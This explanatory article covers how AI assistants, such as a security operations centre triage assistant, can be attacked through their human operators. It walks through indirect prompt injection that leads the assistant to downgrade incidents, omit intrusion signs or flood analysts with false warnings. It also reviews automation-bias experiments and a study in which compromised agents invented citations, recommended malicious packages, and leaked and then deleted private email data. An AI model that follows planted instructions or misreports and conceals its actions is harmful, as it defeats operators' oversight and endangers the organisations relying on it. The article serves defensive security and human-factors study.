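# Attacking AI systems through the people who rely on them: automation bias, operator trust and how to test for compromise

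## What it means to compromise an AI system through its user

Many AI systems used at work summarise documents, rank cases and recommend decisions, and a person then accepts or rejects the output. That person is the operator, and organisations often rely on the operator to catch the system's mistakes. An adversary who influences what the system shows the operator may obtain a harmful decision, made with the operator's full authority, without breaking into a computer. Two older fields are relevant: computer security, which studies how adversaries make systems fail, and the psychology of automation, which began largely with pilots and examines why people follow machines that are wrong.

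### An assistant in a security operations centre

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) works through an example set in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for intrusions. An AI assistant takes in alerts from the centre's monitoring platform. It summarises logs, looks up reports on known threats, recommends a severity level for each incident and drafts notes for the analyst. It can also start a prepared response when an incident meets set criteria.

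Destructive actions require the analyst's approval. This arrangement, in which a person must review or approve what the AI proposes before it takes effect, is called a human in the loop. But much of the assistant's influence comes before the approval step. It ranks incidents, suppresses duplicates, recommends closure and writes the summary the analyst works from. An incident ranked at the bottom may never reach the approval step.

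The centre deploys the assistant to secure a particular outcome, its operational objective. In the example, nobody may downgrade, close or fail to escalate a high-severity incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation. (To escalate an incident is to pass it on for urgent human attention.)

A threat model describes who the adversary is and what they can and cannot reach. In this example, the adversary is an outsider who has no login to the centre's systems, cannot read the assistant's instructions, and cannot alter the model or the response procedures. But the adversary can write text that the assistant will later read, because intruders leave text in logs, emails and web addresses, and an assistant that investigates intrusions has to read it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues call this capability realistic for many centres, because detection tools routinely take in text that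 attackers wrote.

The example is hypothetical, with no reported trial or success rate, so it shows how an attack of this kind would work but not how often it would succeed.

### From planted text to a missed incident

The chain starts when an attacker plants text in something the assistant will read, such as a web page it consults for background on a suspicious address. The assistant takes part of that text as an instruction about how to treat the incident. This is called prompt injection, and it is indirect when, as here, the attacker has no direct access to the AI system.

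In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the weakness to how language models work. Developers stopped SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by making the database keep commands and data apart. A language model predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process inherently separates instructions from data. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that developers will never fully remove the flaw. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with legitimate powers that someone without those powers can manipulate it into using. Allahbakhsh and colleagues cite research that tries to restore the separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data, and conclude only that it remains fragile and hard to validate across a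 workflow of several steps. On either view, a security team has to plan for an assistant that sometimes follows instructions in untrusted text.

The analyst can do little at this point, since the assistant reads the material so that the analyst need not.

The next step in the chain is the AI output, which may give the serious incident a low severity rating, leave signs of the intrusion out of the summary, or recommend closing the incident. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes how a model may explain concisely why an alert is a false positive but leave out weak signals that a human analyst would have investigated. Such an omission can be harder to notice than a false statement because it doesn't contradict anything else on the screen. To break the chain here, the analyst has to compare the summary with something the assistant did not write, such as the fields of the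 original alert.

According to Allahbakhsh and colleagues, human confirmation is a strong control when the analyst has independent evidence, can see where the information came from, understands how uncertain it is, and has the time and authority to challenge the output. It weakens as the AI output becomes the main basis for the analyst's judgement. Much therefore depends on how much time and effort an operator needs to check an output independently. An analyst may catch the manipulation in a minute if they can open the original log beside the summary, but may not try if they must request the log from another team.

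The analyst also lacks the warning that a junior colleague unsure about the same incident would probably give by hedging or passing it to someone senior. Dykstra observes that current AI systems write with nearly constant fluency whether or not the basis is sound, and that the confidence they express is only weakly tied to their reliability. A manipulated summary can therefore read the same as a good one.

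An analyst's decision may not match their judgement. They may doubt the summary but close the incident anyway because forty others are waiting, or find it convincing but escalate because the centre's rules require a second look at any downgrade. The decision is the analyst's last chance to stop the attack, by refusing the recommendation.

If the analyst accepts, the objective fails. The intruder stays in the network longer and the response starts late. An analyst who reopens the closed ticket when another alert comes in from the same machine can limit the harm but can't recover the lost time.

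Allahbakhsh and colleagues' version of the chain has no separate step for the analyst. It runs from the assistant's reasoning to a severity recommendation or a change to the ticket, and then to the failure of triage, the sorting of incidents by urgency. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, give a reason to include the analyst. They argue that an attack that fools only the model is "only halfway successful", because the wrong output still has to affect the final decision. A security assessment that ignores the people who might reject that output will overstate the damage an attacker can do. Assuming that the analyst will catch the bad output understates the damage, which is why Allahbakhsh and colleagues insist that human oversight is a control with its own failure modes. How much the analyst limits the damage in a given workplace depends on the acceptance rate, the share of manipulated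 or wrong AI outputs that the operator follows.

Researchers who attack machine-learning models have seldom studied that second half. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong, and found 9 that engaged meaningfully with human factors. They filtered the list by keywords and text similarity before checking papers by hand, so they may have missed some, but such papers would still be rare unless the search missed a great many.

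### Behavioural compromise

In a penetration test, specialists attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find out what a real adversary could achieve. They have traditionally measured success by what they took or gained control of, such as an administrator's account, a copy of a database or a server. By that standard, the outsider in the example has not penetrated the assistant.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose a wider standard and a six-step procedure for testing against it. They define penetration as "the feasible induction of AI-governed behavior", provided that the behaviour defeats at least one operational objective and the tester has specified the threat model. "Feasible" excludes attacks that need access the threat model denies. "Induction" means that the adversary caused the behaviour, which excludes errors the system would have made anyway. "AI-governed behavior"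 covers anything a learned model materially shapes, including summaries, rankings and recommendations as well as actions. The objective must be written down before the test begins, because otherwise any odd output could count as a security finding.

Behavioural compromise occurs when an adversary makes an AI system behave in a way that causes an operational objective to fail, either directly or through a person's decision. This term is better than "penetration", which suggests a break-in, because the adversary doesn't need to break into the system.

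A compromise requires an adversary, whereas ordinary model errors come from causes such as noisy data, ambiguous cases and conditions unlike those in training. If the assistant underrates an incident because the logs were incomplete, the centre has a quality problem, possibly a severe one, but nobody has attacked it through the assistant. A compromise must also affect the objective. A clumsy phrase in a summary does not count even if an adversary caused it, and neither does a severity rating that the analyst would have set differently but that the escalation policy allows.

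A break-in can also occur without behavioural compromise. An intruder who steals an analyst's password has broken in even if the assistant never behaves differently. The two can overlap, since an intruder with stolen access could alter the assistant's sources and so change its recommendations. Allahbakhsh and colleagues treat the seizure of accounts and machines as one of several routes to the kind of penetration they describe. In the example, the adversary seizes no accounts or machines, so an investigator who examined the assistant afterwards could find its accounts, servers and model as they should be. The evidence would be in what the assistant read, what it wrote and what the analyst did next.

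An AI system can violate the objective directly or indirectly. In a direct violation, the system itself takes the unauthorised or unsafe action, as when the assistant uses its access to the ticketing system to close the incident. In an indirect violation, the system influences a person's judgement so that the person acts against the objective, as when the assistant recommends closing the incident and the analyst closes it.

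Indirect violations reveal a weakness in the framework. The failure criteria for the example mostly concern the assistant's output. The test counts a violation as soon as the assistant omits relevant signs of intrusion from the summary or recommends closure against the evidence. If a sceptical analyst escalates the serious incident anyway, the adversary has still succeeded by those criteria. Elsewhere in the same work, Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe a category that fits this case better, "behavioral susceptibility", in which an adversary can influence a system but has not yet defeated an objective. Behavioural compromise in the sense given above requires the objective to fail, so a manipulated summary that the analyst catches is a failed attack, though it also warns that the assistant can be manipulated.

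The objective requires both sufficient evidence and human confirmation. A deceived analyst who signs off still provides the confirmation, so the record shows that the incident went through human review. Dykstra lists the gap between recorded approvals and meaningful human judgement as one of the new mismatches that attackers can exploit, and warns that oversight without adequate information becomes "an accountability ritual rather than a security mechanism". A reader cannot tell from an approval log alone whether the analyst tested the evidence or repeated the summary.

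*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a list of ten leading risks involving AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps by using tools such as email, files or code. OWASP is a community that publishes security guidance. The list uses the name "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" for the risk that a polished explanation leads an operator to approve a harmful action. The announcement states that none of the ten risks is theoretical, but it names a real case for only six of them, and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation is not one of those six.

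### The operator's errors

Long before language models, psychologists used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including evidence that contradicts it. An analyst shows this bias by accepting a reassuring summary when a log entry on the same screen points to an intrusion.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong automated advice, as when an analyst closes an alert about a live intrusion because the assistant recommended it. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when an analyst never looks at a second infected machine because the assistant left it out of its summary. The research behind these terms mostly concerned automation that failed by accident, but an adversary who controls part of what the assistant reads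 has some choice over which error to try to cause.

The European Union's AI Act covers automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output (consolidated text of July 2026, European Commission's *Article 14* page). Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must supply them in a way that lets human overseers remain aware of this tendency and disregard, override or reverse the output. A security assistant may not fall into that class, but the provision is a fair test of what oversight can offer. Our analyst might meet all of its conditions, knowing about automation bias and having an override button, and still be unable to tell which of today's summaries an outsider has influenced.

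Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is the act of following its output. An analyst may say in a survey that the assistant is unreliable, yet accept its ratings all afternoon because the queue is long. Another may think highly of it but still check every major incident by hand. *Trust in Automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), concludes that trust guides reliance where complexity and unexpected situations make a complete understanding of the automation impractical, as they do in a busy operations centre. But an attacker benefits from what the analyst does, so measuring trust alone does little to predict whether the attack will work.

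Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. For example, the analyst accepts the assistant's correct finding that two alerts are duplicates but overrides its low rating of a real intrusion. Lee and See describe two ways that reliance can be inappropriate. Misuse is relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold, and disuse is rejecting capabilities that it does have. An analyst who ignored the assistant altogether would be safe from manipulated summaries, but would have to read every alert unaided and might miss some. Blanket suspicion is therefore a poor defence, and the analyst has to judge the output case by case while an adversary tries to make bad output look good.

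Whether a human reviewer stops such an attack or completes it depends on how people respond to wrong advice under working conditions. Researchers have measured this in laboratories, in medicine and among security analysts.

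## How people come to over-rely on automated advice, and why attackers gain from it

The first experiments on automation bias measured what people do when a computer aid gives them wrong advice. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues ran them in the 1990s, some with students on a simplified flying task and some with professional pilots in simulators. The researchers planted the aid's errors, so the participants were in much the same position as an analyst using an AI assistant that an outsider has influenced.

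### The cockpit experiments

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on part of this work, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each student completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes at a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which demanded most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or the pointer on a gauge moved into a red zone.

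Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response, while the other half had only the map and gauges. The researchers told the first group that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six that required a response, and on six others it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted.

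Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), which are omission errors. Students without an aid missed 0.18 (3%). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students made a commission error by following it 65% of the time (3.92 of six on average), and nearly a quarter followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gave the same percentages when it covered the version the team published in 1999.

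The students followed wrong instructions from the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average they estimated that it had announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. In a questionnaire after the flights, those who made more errors tended to agree that the aid made them more accurate and let them offload responsibility for the map and gauges. The correlations were fairly strong, between 0.44 and 0.66, but the students answered after making the errors, so these beliefs may not have caused them.

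Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The gain came from the events on which the aid was right. A manager who compared the two totals would keep the aid, which would be the right decision if its failures were accidental and did no more harm than its successes did good. But an attacker has reason to cause failures deliberately and to choose the ones that do the most harm.

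Students working for course credit have little at stake in a simulation. *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the crew-alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flights, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of an engine fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

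These pilots knew the right rule but broke it. A survey of their trust in the alerting system would have shown healthy scepticism and would not have predicted what they did.

*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) recounts that some pilots in these studies also "remembered" several indicators that confirmed the fire and cited them to justify shutting down the engine, though those indicators had not been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory and attributes it to a tendency to see what one expects to see, which experience can strengthen. If the same thing happens in a security operations centre, an analyst who closed a ticket because of a manipulated summary might sincerely report having checked the log, so an investigator would need a record of what was on the screen.

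Mosier also reports that pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful people may simply feel more accountable. But it suggests that error rates differ among people using the same display.

### Why people miss evidence in front of them

Skitka offered several explanations to Aviation Today, most of them about motivation. People take mental shortcuts. They put in less effort in a group than alone, and may treat the computer as a member of the group. They may also regard the computer as an authority that knows better than they do.

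Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, put more weight on attention. They reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, and argued that the two overlap because both depend on how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks cannot watch them all closely, and the automated task seems to need the least watching, so the operator attends to the others. Each hour without a problem seems to justify this, and when the automation does fail, the operator is looking elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as beginners, mainly when other tasks competed for attention. The students in Skitka's experiment were in that situation, since the joystick kept them busy throughout.

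Operators can follow wrong advice without examining the other evidence, but examining it may not be enough. They can look straight at a contradictory reading and not take it in, or notice the contradiction and decide that the machine is probably right. An access log could show that an analyst opened the original alert, but not whether the analyst noticed the contradiction.

For this reason the word "over-reliance" can mislead. Alberdi (2009) warns that the term may reflect a misunderstanding of why these errors happen and so lead to ineffective remedies, such as training or new procedures that address only some of the causes. A second experiment by Skitka partly supports this. She told one group of students that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they had to, and found no reliable difference in how many wrong instructions the two groups followed.

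*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of industrial control rooms automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask the person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare faults over long periods, however willing they are, and they lose skill at tasks they no longer perform. Because the machine handles the easy cases, operators get little practice before they have to step in on the cases that demand the most skill.

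Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) covered a study indicating that pilots who rely too much on cockpit automation can lose the critical thinking skills they need in unexpected situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can also weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. An analyst who has spent a year reading an assistant's summaries may well be slower at reading raw logs than when they started, and so take longer to check a summary and find less when they do.

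Errors are also harder to find when they are rare, because people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Searchers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

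Those percentages come from searching pictures, so they do not carry over to checking a summary for signs of manipulation. But if the pattern does, a more accurate assistant makes fewer errors, and the analyst is more likely to miss each one. This tradeoff is usually worthwhile for accidental errors, because there are fewer of them in total. It is less favorable when an adversary causes the errors, because improving the assistant's ordinary accuracy does not necessarily reduce the number of attacks.

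### When checking is worth the effort

An attentive operator still has to decide which outputs to check, because checking everything would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. A simple model shows when a check is worthwhile.

Let p be the chance, as the operator sees it, that an output is wrong. Let q be the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss if nobody finds it, and c the verification cost, which is the time and effort the check takes, expressed in the same units as the loss. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check, the operator always pays c and still suffers the loss when the output is wrong and the check misses the error, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − q) × L. The second amount is smaller, and checking pays, when

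p × q × L > c

The left-hand side is the loss the check is expected to prevent. The model assumes that every error found is corrected in time, and that checking never leads the operator to reject a correct output.

In an invented example, an analyst believes that one severity rating in a hundred is wrong (p = 0.01) and that opening the original log would reveal four in five of those errors (q = 0.8). The incident looks minor, so the analyst puts the loss from a wrong rating at 1,000 (L) and the effort of opening the log at 10 (c), in the same units. The expected benefit of checking is 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8, which is less than 10, so the analyst accepts the rating without checking.

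Never checking is a reasonable policy for incidents that really are like this. Over 10,000 incidents, an analyst who never checks lets through 100 errors, which cost 100,000. An analyst who always checks spends 100,000 on checking and still misses 20 errors, which cost another 20,000.

Now suppose that an adversary has made an incident worth 100,000 look like one worth 1,000. The analyst's calculation stays the same, because it relies on the incident's appearance and the assistant's past record, and neither reveals the attack. But this rating is certainly wrong, so the true value of p is 1, and the true loss is 100,000. The benefit of checking is therefore 1 × 0.8 × 100,000 = 80,000, at a cost of 10.

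| Situation | p | q | L | Expected benefit of a check costing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The incident as the analyst sees it | 0.01 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 8 |
| A minor incident that an adversary has caused the assistant to misrate | 1 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 800 |
| A serious incident that an adversary has made look minor | 1 | 0.8 | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| The same serious incident, when the check cannot reveal the error | 1 | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |

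Analysts base their trust in an assistant on how reliable it is on average, but an attacker chooses which case to exploit. An assistant can be right 99 times in 100, and the analyst can have good reason to believe this, yet it can still be wrong about the one incident an attacker has carefully prepared. Most of the attacker's advantage therefore doesn't depend on the analyst being careless.

The analyst could allow for this by assuming that a small share of incidents are attacks. In the invented case, checking every incident becomes worthwhile once more than about one in 40,000 is a serious incident in disguise. The analyst could not learn such a rate from experience, because a single attack among 40,000 incidents would leave the assistant's error rate unchanged at about 1%, and the analyst might never learn of it. The analyst therefore has to base any estimate of the threat on information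 from outside the queue, such as the organisation's knowledge of who might want to attack it and what they could reach.

Research on human behaviour partly fits the model. Fan and colleagues reviewed studies of what makes people rely on AI and report that people tend to follow it when deadlines are tight or checking takes more effort, and that having longer to decide gives them time to verify. People confident in their own judgement are less inclined to defer, which makes sense if they expect their own checks to find something. The findings on high stakes are less consistent. Fan and colleagues cite work in which people became more willing to use AI when errors had serious consequences, but also describe users who inspect high-stakes decisions more closely and prefer their own judgement in extremely risky tasks. If people do check more carefully when they know the stakes are high, an attacker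 can prevent this by disguising the stakes.

Time pressure can make people check less carefully even when they have noticed a conflict. Mosier describes a study in which pilots who met contradictory information took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. When they had to decide quickly, their search was significantly less thorough, they tended to miss relevant information and their diagnoses were less accurate.

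The false engine fire does not fit the model well. The pilots could have looked at the other indicators, and both a real fire and a needless shutdown would have been serious, so a check should have been far more than worth the effort. Perhaps the fear of a real fire made the delay seem dangerous. But the pilots' answers afterwards suggest that they would have endorsed a check if they had stopped to think about it. While the model explains why a sensible operator leaves many outputs unchecked, operators also miss errors they could have found with almost no effort, which the attentional account explains.

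### When both safeguards use the same evidence

An organisation that has an analyst check an AI assistant's advice may count the two as separate safeguards. Whether they are separate depends on where the analyst's evidence comes from.

Suppose the assistant misrates one serious incident in a hundred, and an analyst who reads the original logs catches four out of five of those mistakes. Then one serious incident in 500 gets past both of them. This calculation holds only if the analyst's chance of catching a mistake does not depend on what the assistant wrote. If the analyst sees only a summary that omits the signs of intrusion, nearly every mistake gets through, however long the analyst spends checking the summary. The rate is then close to one in a hundred, the same as with no analyst. The last row of the table shows this case, where q is zero.

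Skitka's first experiment shows that an automated aid and the person using it can fail together even when the person has independent evidence. Although the gauges were on the same screen, students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed about 3% of those events. Having the aid made students watch the gauges less closely, which weakened the check that was supposed to catch its failures.

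Adding a second person may not reduce errors. In Skitka's second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs as pilot and co-pilot, with both responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors than the students who worked alone. The co-pilots also had to do multiplication problems, to simulate a real co-pilot's other duties. A second person with nothing else to do might have caught more errors, but second reviewers at work usually have other duties too.

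Mosier gives a more general account of why checks in computerised workplaces go wrong. She distinguishes correspondence, which is whether a judgement matches the world, from coherence, which is whether the available information is consistent. Early pilots judged correspondence directly by looking out of the window. A modern pilot in cloud cannot, and has to check that the instruments agree with one another and with the phase of flight. Coherent readings are a good guide to the world as long as the instruments are accurate.

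A display may look coherent when it isn't. Mosier cites the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators believe the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had left the system in a different mode, in which the same setting produced a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft hit a mountain several miles short of the airport. The two setups looked very similar, and only careful analysis of the mode would have revealed the difference. Mosier adds that decision aids often make such analysis difficult because they process the data first and show only what the designers thought necessary.

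An AI assistant that reads text planted by an attacker can produce a severity rating, a summary and draft notes that all agree, because the same text influenced all three. An analyst who compares them will find them consistent even if they are wrong. Only a source outside the assistant, such as the original alert, could expose the attack. A second AI system that reads the same text may not help, since the text could mislead both.

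Accidental failures can also affect the assistant and the analyst together, as when the logs are incomplete and neither can see what is missing. But when a failure is accidental, an obvious sign elsewhere may still reveal the gap in the summary. An adversary who wants the incident closed has a strong reason to avoid leaving such a sign.

### Whether visible errors limit an attack

Fan and colleagues argue, however, that attacks which cause errors also erode the trust they depend on, an effect they call a "self-limiting trust-performance feedback loop". People trust an AI system largely because it performs well, and they lose trust quickly when they see it fail. After a few conspicuous errors, they often hesitate to use it again. Once they stop relying on it, the adversary can no longer influence their decisions through it. Stronger or more frequent attacks make people stop relying on the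 system sooner.

The argument is persuasive when people discover errors quickly. A driver whose navigation system sends them into a field will be wary of the next instruction. The argument also applies to an adversary who needs to succeed many times with the same operator, or who can only cause crude errors. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, more frequent attacks were not always more effective. But the simulations had no human participants, so this result depends on the researchers' rules for how trust rises and falls.

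The feedback loop that corrects over-reliance is much weaker against rare, plausible errors, because it depends on the operator finding out that an output was wrong. An analyst who closes an incident because of a reassuring summary usually sees no more of it, and an intruder has good reason to stay quiet. To the analyst, a wrong closure looks the same as a right one until something else goes wrong, which may be weeks later.

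The analyst also has to see the error as a reason to change how they use the assistant. If the assistant already misrates one incident in a hundred, one more looks normal. The analyst may even be right to carry on as before if the error is accidental.

Operators who notice a system's errors do not always stop relying on it. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid failed on 12 of 100 events in little more than an hour. The students noticed, but still followed most of its wrong instructions. They had little to lose, and professionals who have suffered from an error may react more strongly. Even so, the result counts against assuming that trust and reliance fall together.

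Fan and colleagues observe that when a model is accurate on the first few tasks, users relax their checks and may then miss a significant error. The feedback loop may therefore limit how often an adversary can succeed without limiting the damage from one success. For an objective such as escalating every serious incident, a single success is enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists harms from automation bias that range from false legal accusations to deaths, which are serious even if they happen only once.

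### Leading people to ignore a sound system

Some attacks end when the analyst stops trusting the assistant, but others may aim to cause that loss of trust. An adversary who wants to hide an intrusion could try to make the assistant reassure the analyst, or could try to make it give so many false warnings that the analyst ignores it. The assistant may then rate the real intrusion correctly and recommend escalation, but the analyst closes the alert anyway.

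A model similar to the checking model applies to warnings. Investigating a warning is worthwhile when the chance that it is real, multiplied by the loss that investigating would prevent, exceeds the cost of investigating. Suppose a centre receives 20 urgent warnings a week and half are real. Each investigation costs 100, and investigating a real warning prevents a loss of 1,000. The expected benefit of each investigation is 500, so the analyst investigates them all. If an adversary causes another 180 false warnings a week, only one in 20 is real and the expected benefit falls to 50, which is less than the cost of investigating. The analyst then has good reason to ignore a typical warning, even though the assistant still flags every real intrusion.

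This would count as a behavioural compromise if, as a result, nobody escalated a serious incident. It would look quite unlike automation bias, though, because the analyst rejected the assistant's advice.

Giving up a sound system does harm even if no intrusion is missed. In Skitka's first experiment, on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, students who had it responded correctly about 94% of the time, and students without it about 82%. An operator who has learned to disregard an aid loses that benefit on every ordinary case, and may be worse off than someone who never had it if the skills Bainbridge worried about have already faded.

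Fan and colleagues treat the possibility that users will stop relying on the system mainly as a limit on the attacker, which is correct if the attacker wants wrong outputs to be accepted. But an attacker who wants to deprive an organisation of a working system benefits from obvious errors and has no need to make them plausible. Measuring only how often users accept wrong outputs would miss this harm, because an analyst who rejected everything the assistant produced would have a perfect score.

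## Experiments with manipulated AI output

The aids in Skitka's and Mosier's experiments gave short messages, such as an instruction or a fire warning. A language model writes summaries, ranks options and gives reasons, so an adversary who influences it has more ways to mislead the reader. In the security operations centre, a manipulated assistant might falsely state, for example, that a suspicious address belongs to a supplier, or omit the one log entry that points to an intrusion. It might describe the incident accurately but rank it last, or support a wrong severity rating with a persuasive explanation. It might also present a guess with too much confidence.

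An analyst who checked the supplier list would catch the false statement, but would notice a manipulated ranking only by reading the incidents near the bottom. A persuasive explanation may contain sound reasoning based on a false claim, so an analyst who checks only the reasoning will accept it.

Researchers have tested some kinds of manipulated output more than others. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had people work with compromised AI agents that made false statements and changed rankings. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) and *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) examine persuasive explanations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion over a whole conversation. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*,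 Wirth (2026) changed a model's ranking of job applicants but did not show the result to a recruiter. None of the five studies tests omission or unwarranted confidence on its own.

### Working with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues built nine tasks, each with an AI agent to help, and compromised every agent through the material it read, the information it stored or the description of one of its tools.

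| Task | What the compromised agent did | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Put an odd spelling into a letter | Altered wording |
| Choose the best candidate from CVs | Ranked one candidate too high | Changed ranking |
| Write a medical report | Overstated a patient's depression score | False statement |
| Assess a job candidate's code | Misjudged its quality | False statement |
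| Answer a question from web sources | Stopped searching and invented citations | False statement |
| Find a software package | Recommended a malicious one | Harmful recommendation |
| Book an appointment and a flight | Copied health details into the flight booking | Unrequested disclosure |
| Review and answer email | Sent private data to the adversary, then deleted the messages | Concealed action |
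| Choose a means of transport | Overstated a competitor's price | False statement that changed a ranking |

The email task comes closest to testing omission, because the agent removed the evidence of what it had done.

The 303 participants were recruited online, and each did three of the tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. A tutorial encouraged them to concentrate as they would in a real job. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In preliminary trials the attacks took effect 98.9% of the time, so almost everyone encountered them. Participants filled in a questionnaire on each task, reporting whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output and, if so, what.

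Each participant also received one of three kinds of warning. Some saw a static notice at the start of the session, and others saw a small icon and a reminder beside every response. The rest got an alert that interrupted them whenever the agent produced suspicious output, and they had to acknowledge the alert before going on.

Participants reported something odd in 8.6% of cases with only the static notice, 20.0% with the persistent reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. Fewer could describe the attack correctly, 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert. Before the tasks, about three quarters of the participants said they often checked AI output.

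Many participants seem to have been too absorbed in the task to look for trouble, much like the students using joysticks in Skitka's experiment. Only 24% of those who received the static notice registered it. One IT professional missed the risk alerts because "I was more focused on solving problems". Another participant, a student, described checking the agent's first few results and trusting the rest once those proved right.

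The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. Reports of something odd rose from 6.3% under the static notice to 40% under the alert in the cover letter task, and from 9.8% to 50% in the web search task. In the transport and email tasks, they rose only to 15%, from 7.9% and 9.3% respectively. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of verification, since a person can check the format of a letter at a glance but needs much longer to check prices or the authenticity of an email. This agrees with the simple model of when checking is worthwhile. An alert makes the operator think an output is more likely to be wrong, but does not make the check easier or more likely to succeed. However, the tasks also differed in the type of attack, and each alert figure seems to be based on about 20 people.

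Among participants who missed the attack, those who had seen the reminder or the alert often said that they trusted AI more afterwards. They seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was well protected. Adding warnings to an assistant could therefore make some analysts less careful, and a security team would not discover this by asking them whether they felt safer.

### What the warning results can support

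Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but the figure fits a share of tasks. No whole number of people out of 183, the group size they report, gives 8.6%, while 47 of the 549 tasks those people completed does. They also count 85 of 303 participants who noticed an attack, so 28% noticed something at least once in three attempts. The rate per task is more relevant for an adversary with a single chance, and it is low under all three warnings.

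| Warning | Group size in the account of the method | Group size in the results | Tasks with something odd reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 101 | 183 | 47 of 549 (8.6%) |
| Persistent reminder | 103 | 60 | 36 of 180 (20.0%) |
| Interrupting alert | 99 | 60 | 45 of 180 (25.0%) |

The two conflicting sets of group sizes are a more serious problem. Both add up to 303, but they cannot both be right, and Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. They write that random assignment produced balanced groups, which is true only of the first set. Equal random assignment would almost never produce groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the researchers recruited the groups at different times, or moved people between them for the analysis, the groups may have differed in ways other than the warning they saw.

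If the groups were comparable, the gap between the static notice and either of the other warnings is too large to attribute to chance. The gap between the reminder and the alert, 36 against 45 out of 180, could be due to chance. If those two warnings worked equally well, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in four. Li and colleagues conclude that an effective warning has to interrupt people, but their data on noticing do not show that the interrupting alert was better than the quiet reminder.

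It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better detection. "Noticing" included anyone who answered "unsure". Every task contained an attack, so a participant who answered "yes" each time without reading anything would have scored 100%. Warnings make people suspicious, and suspicious people may also report oddities in unmanipulated output. Signal detection measures can separate the ability to recognise an attack from a general readiness to report one, but they require some attack-free tasks.

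The rise in correct descriptions, from 2.7% to 17.2%, is better evidence, because a suspicious person who has found nothing cannot describe the attack. The alert may still have helped by pointing to the right output. The alert also appeared only when something was wrong, whereas a real detector would miss some attacks and raise false alarms.

In a sample questionnaire for the cover letter task, participants are asked whether they noticed anything, then told that one letter contained manipulated content and asked how serious that would be. Anyone who read this before starting the next task knew that the study involved manipulated content, which would tend to raise later detection scores. The detection rate among people with no such hint may therefore be even lower than 8.6%.

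The most quoted finding is likely to be the "Expert's Paradox", Li and colleagues' term for technical professionals noticing fewer attacks than other people. Under the static notice, professionals reported something odd in 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%), compared with 33 of 342 (9.6%) for general users. A standard test gives a probability of about 0.24 that a gap at least this large would arise by chance if the two groups were equally observant. Professionals also scored lower under the other two warnings, but combining all three comparisons lowers the probability only to about 0.17. Both calculations treat each person's three tasks as independent, which makes the gap look more reliable than it is.

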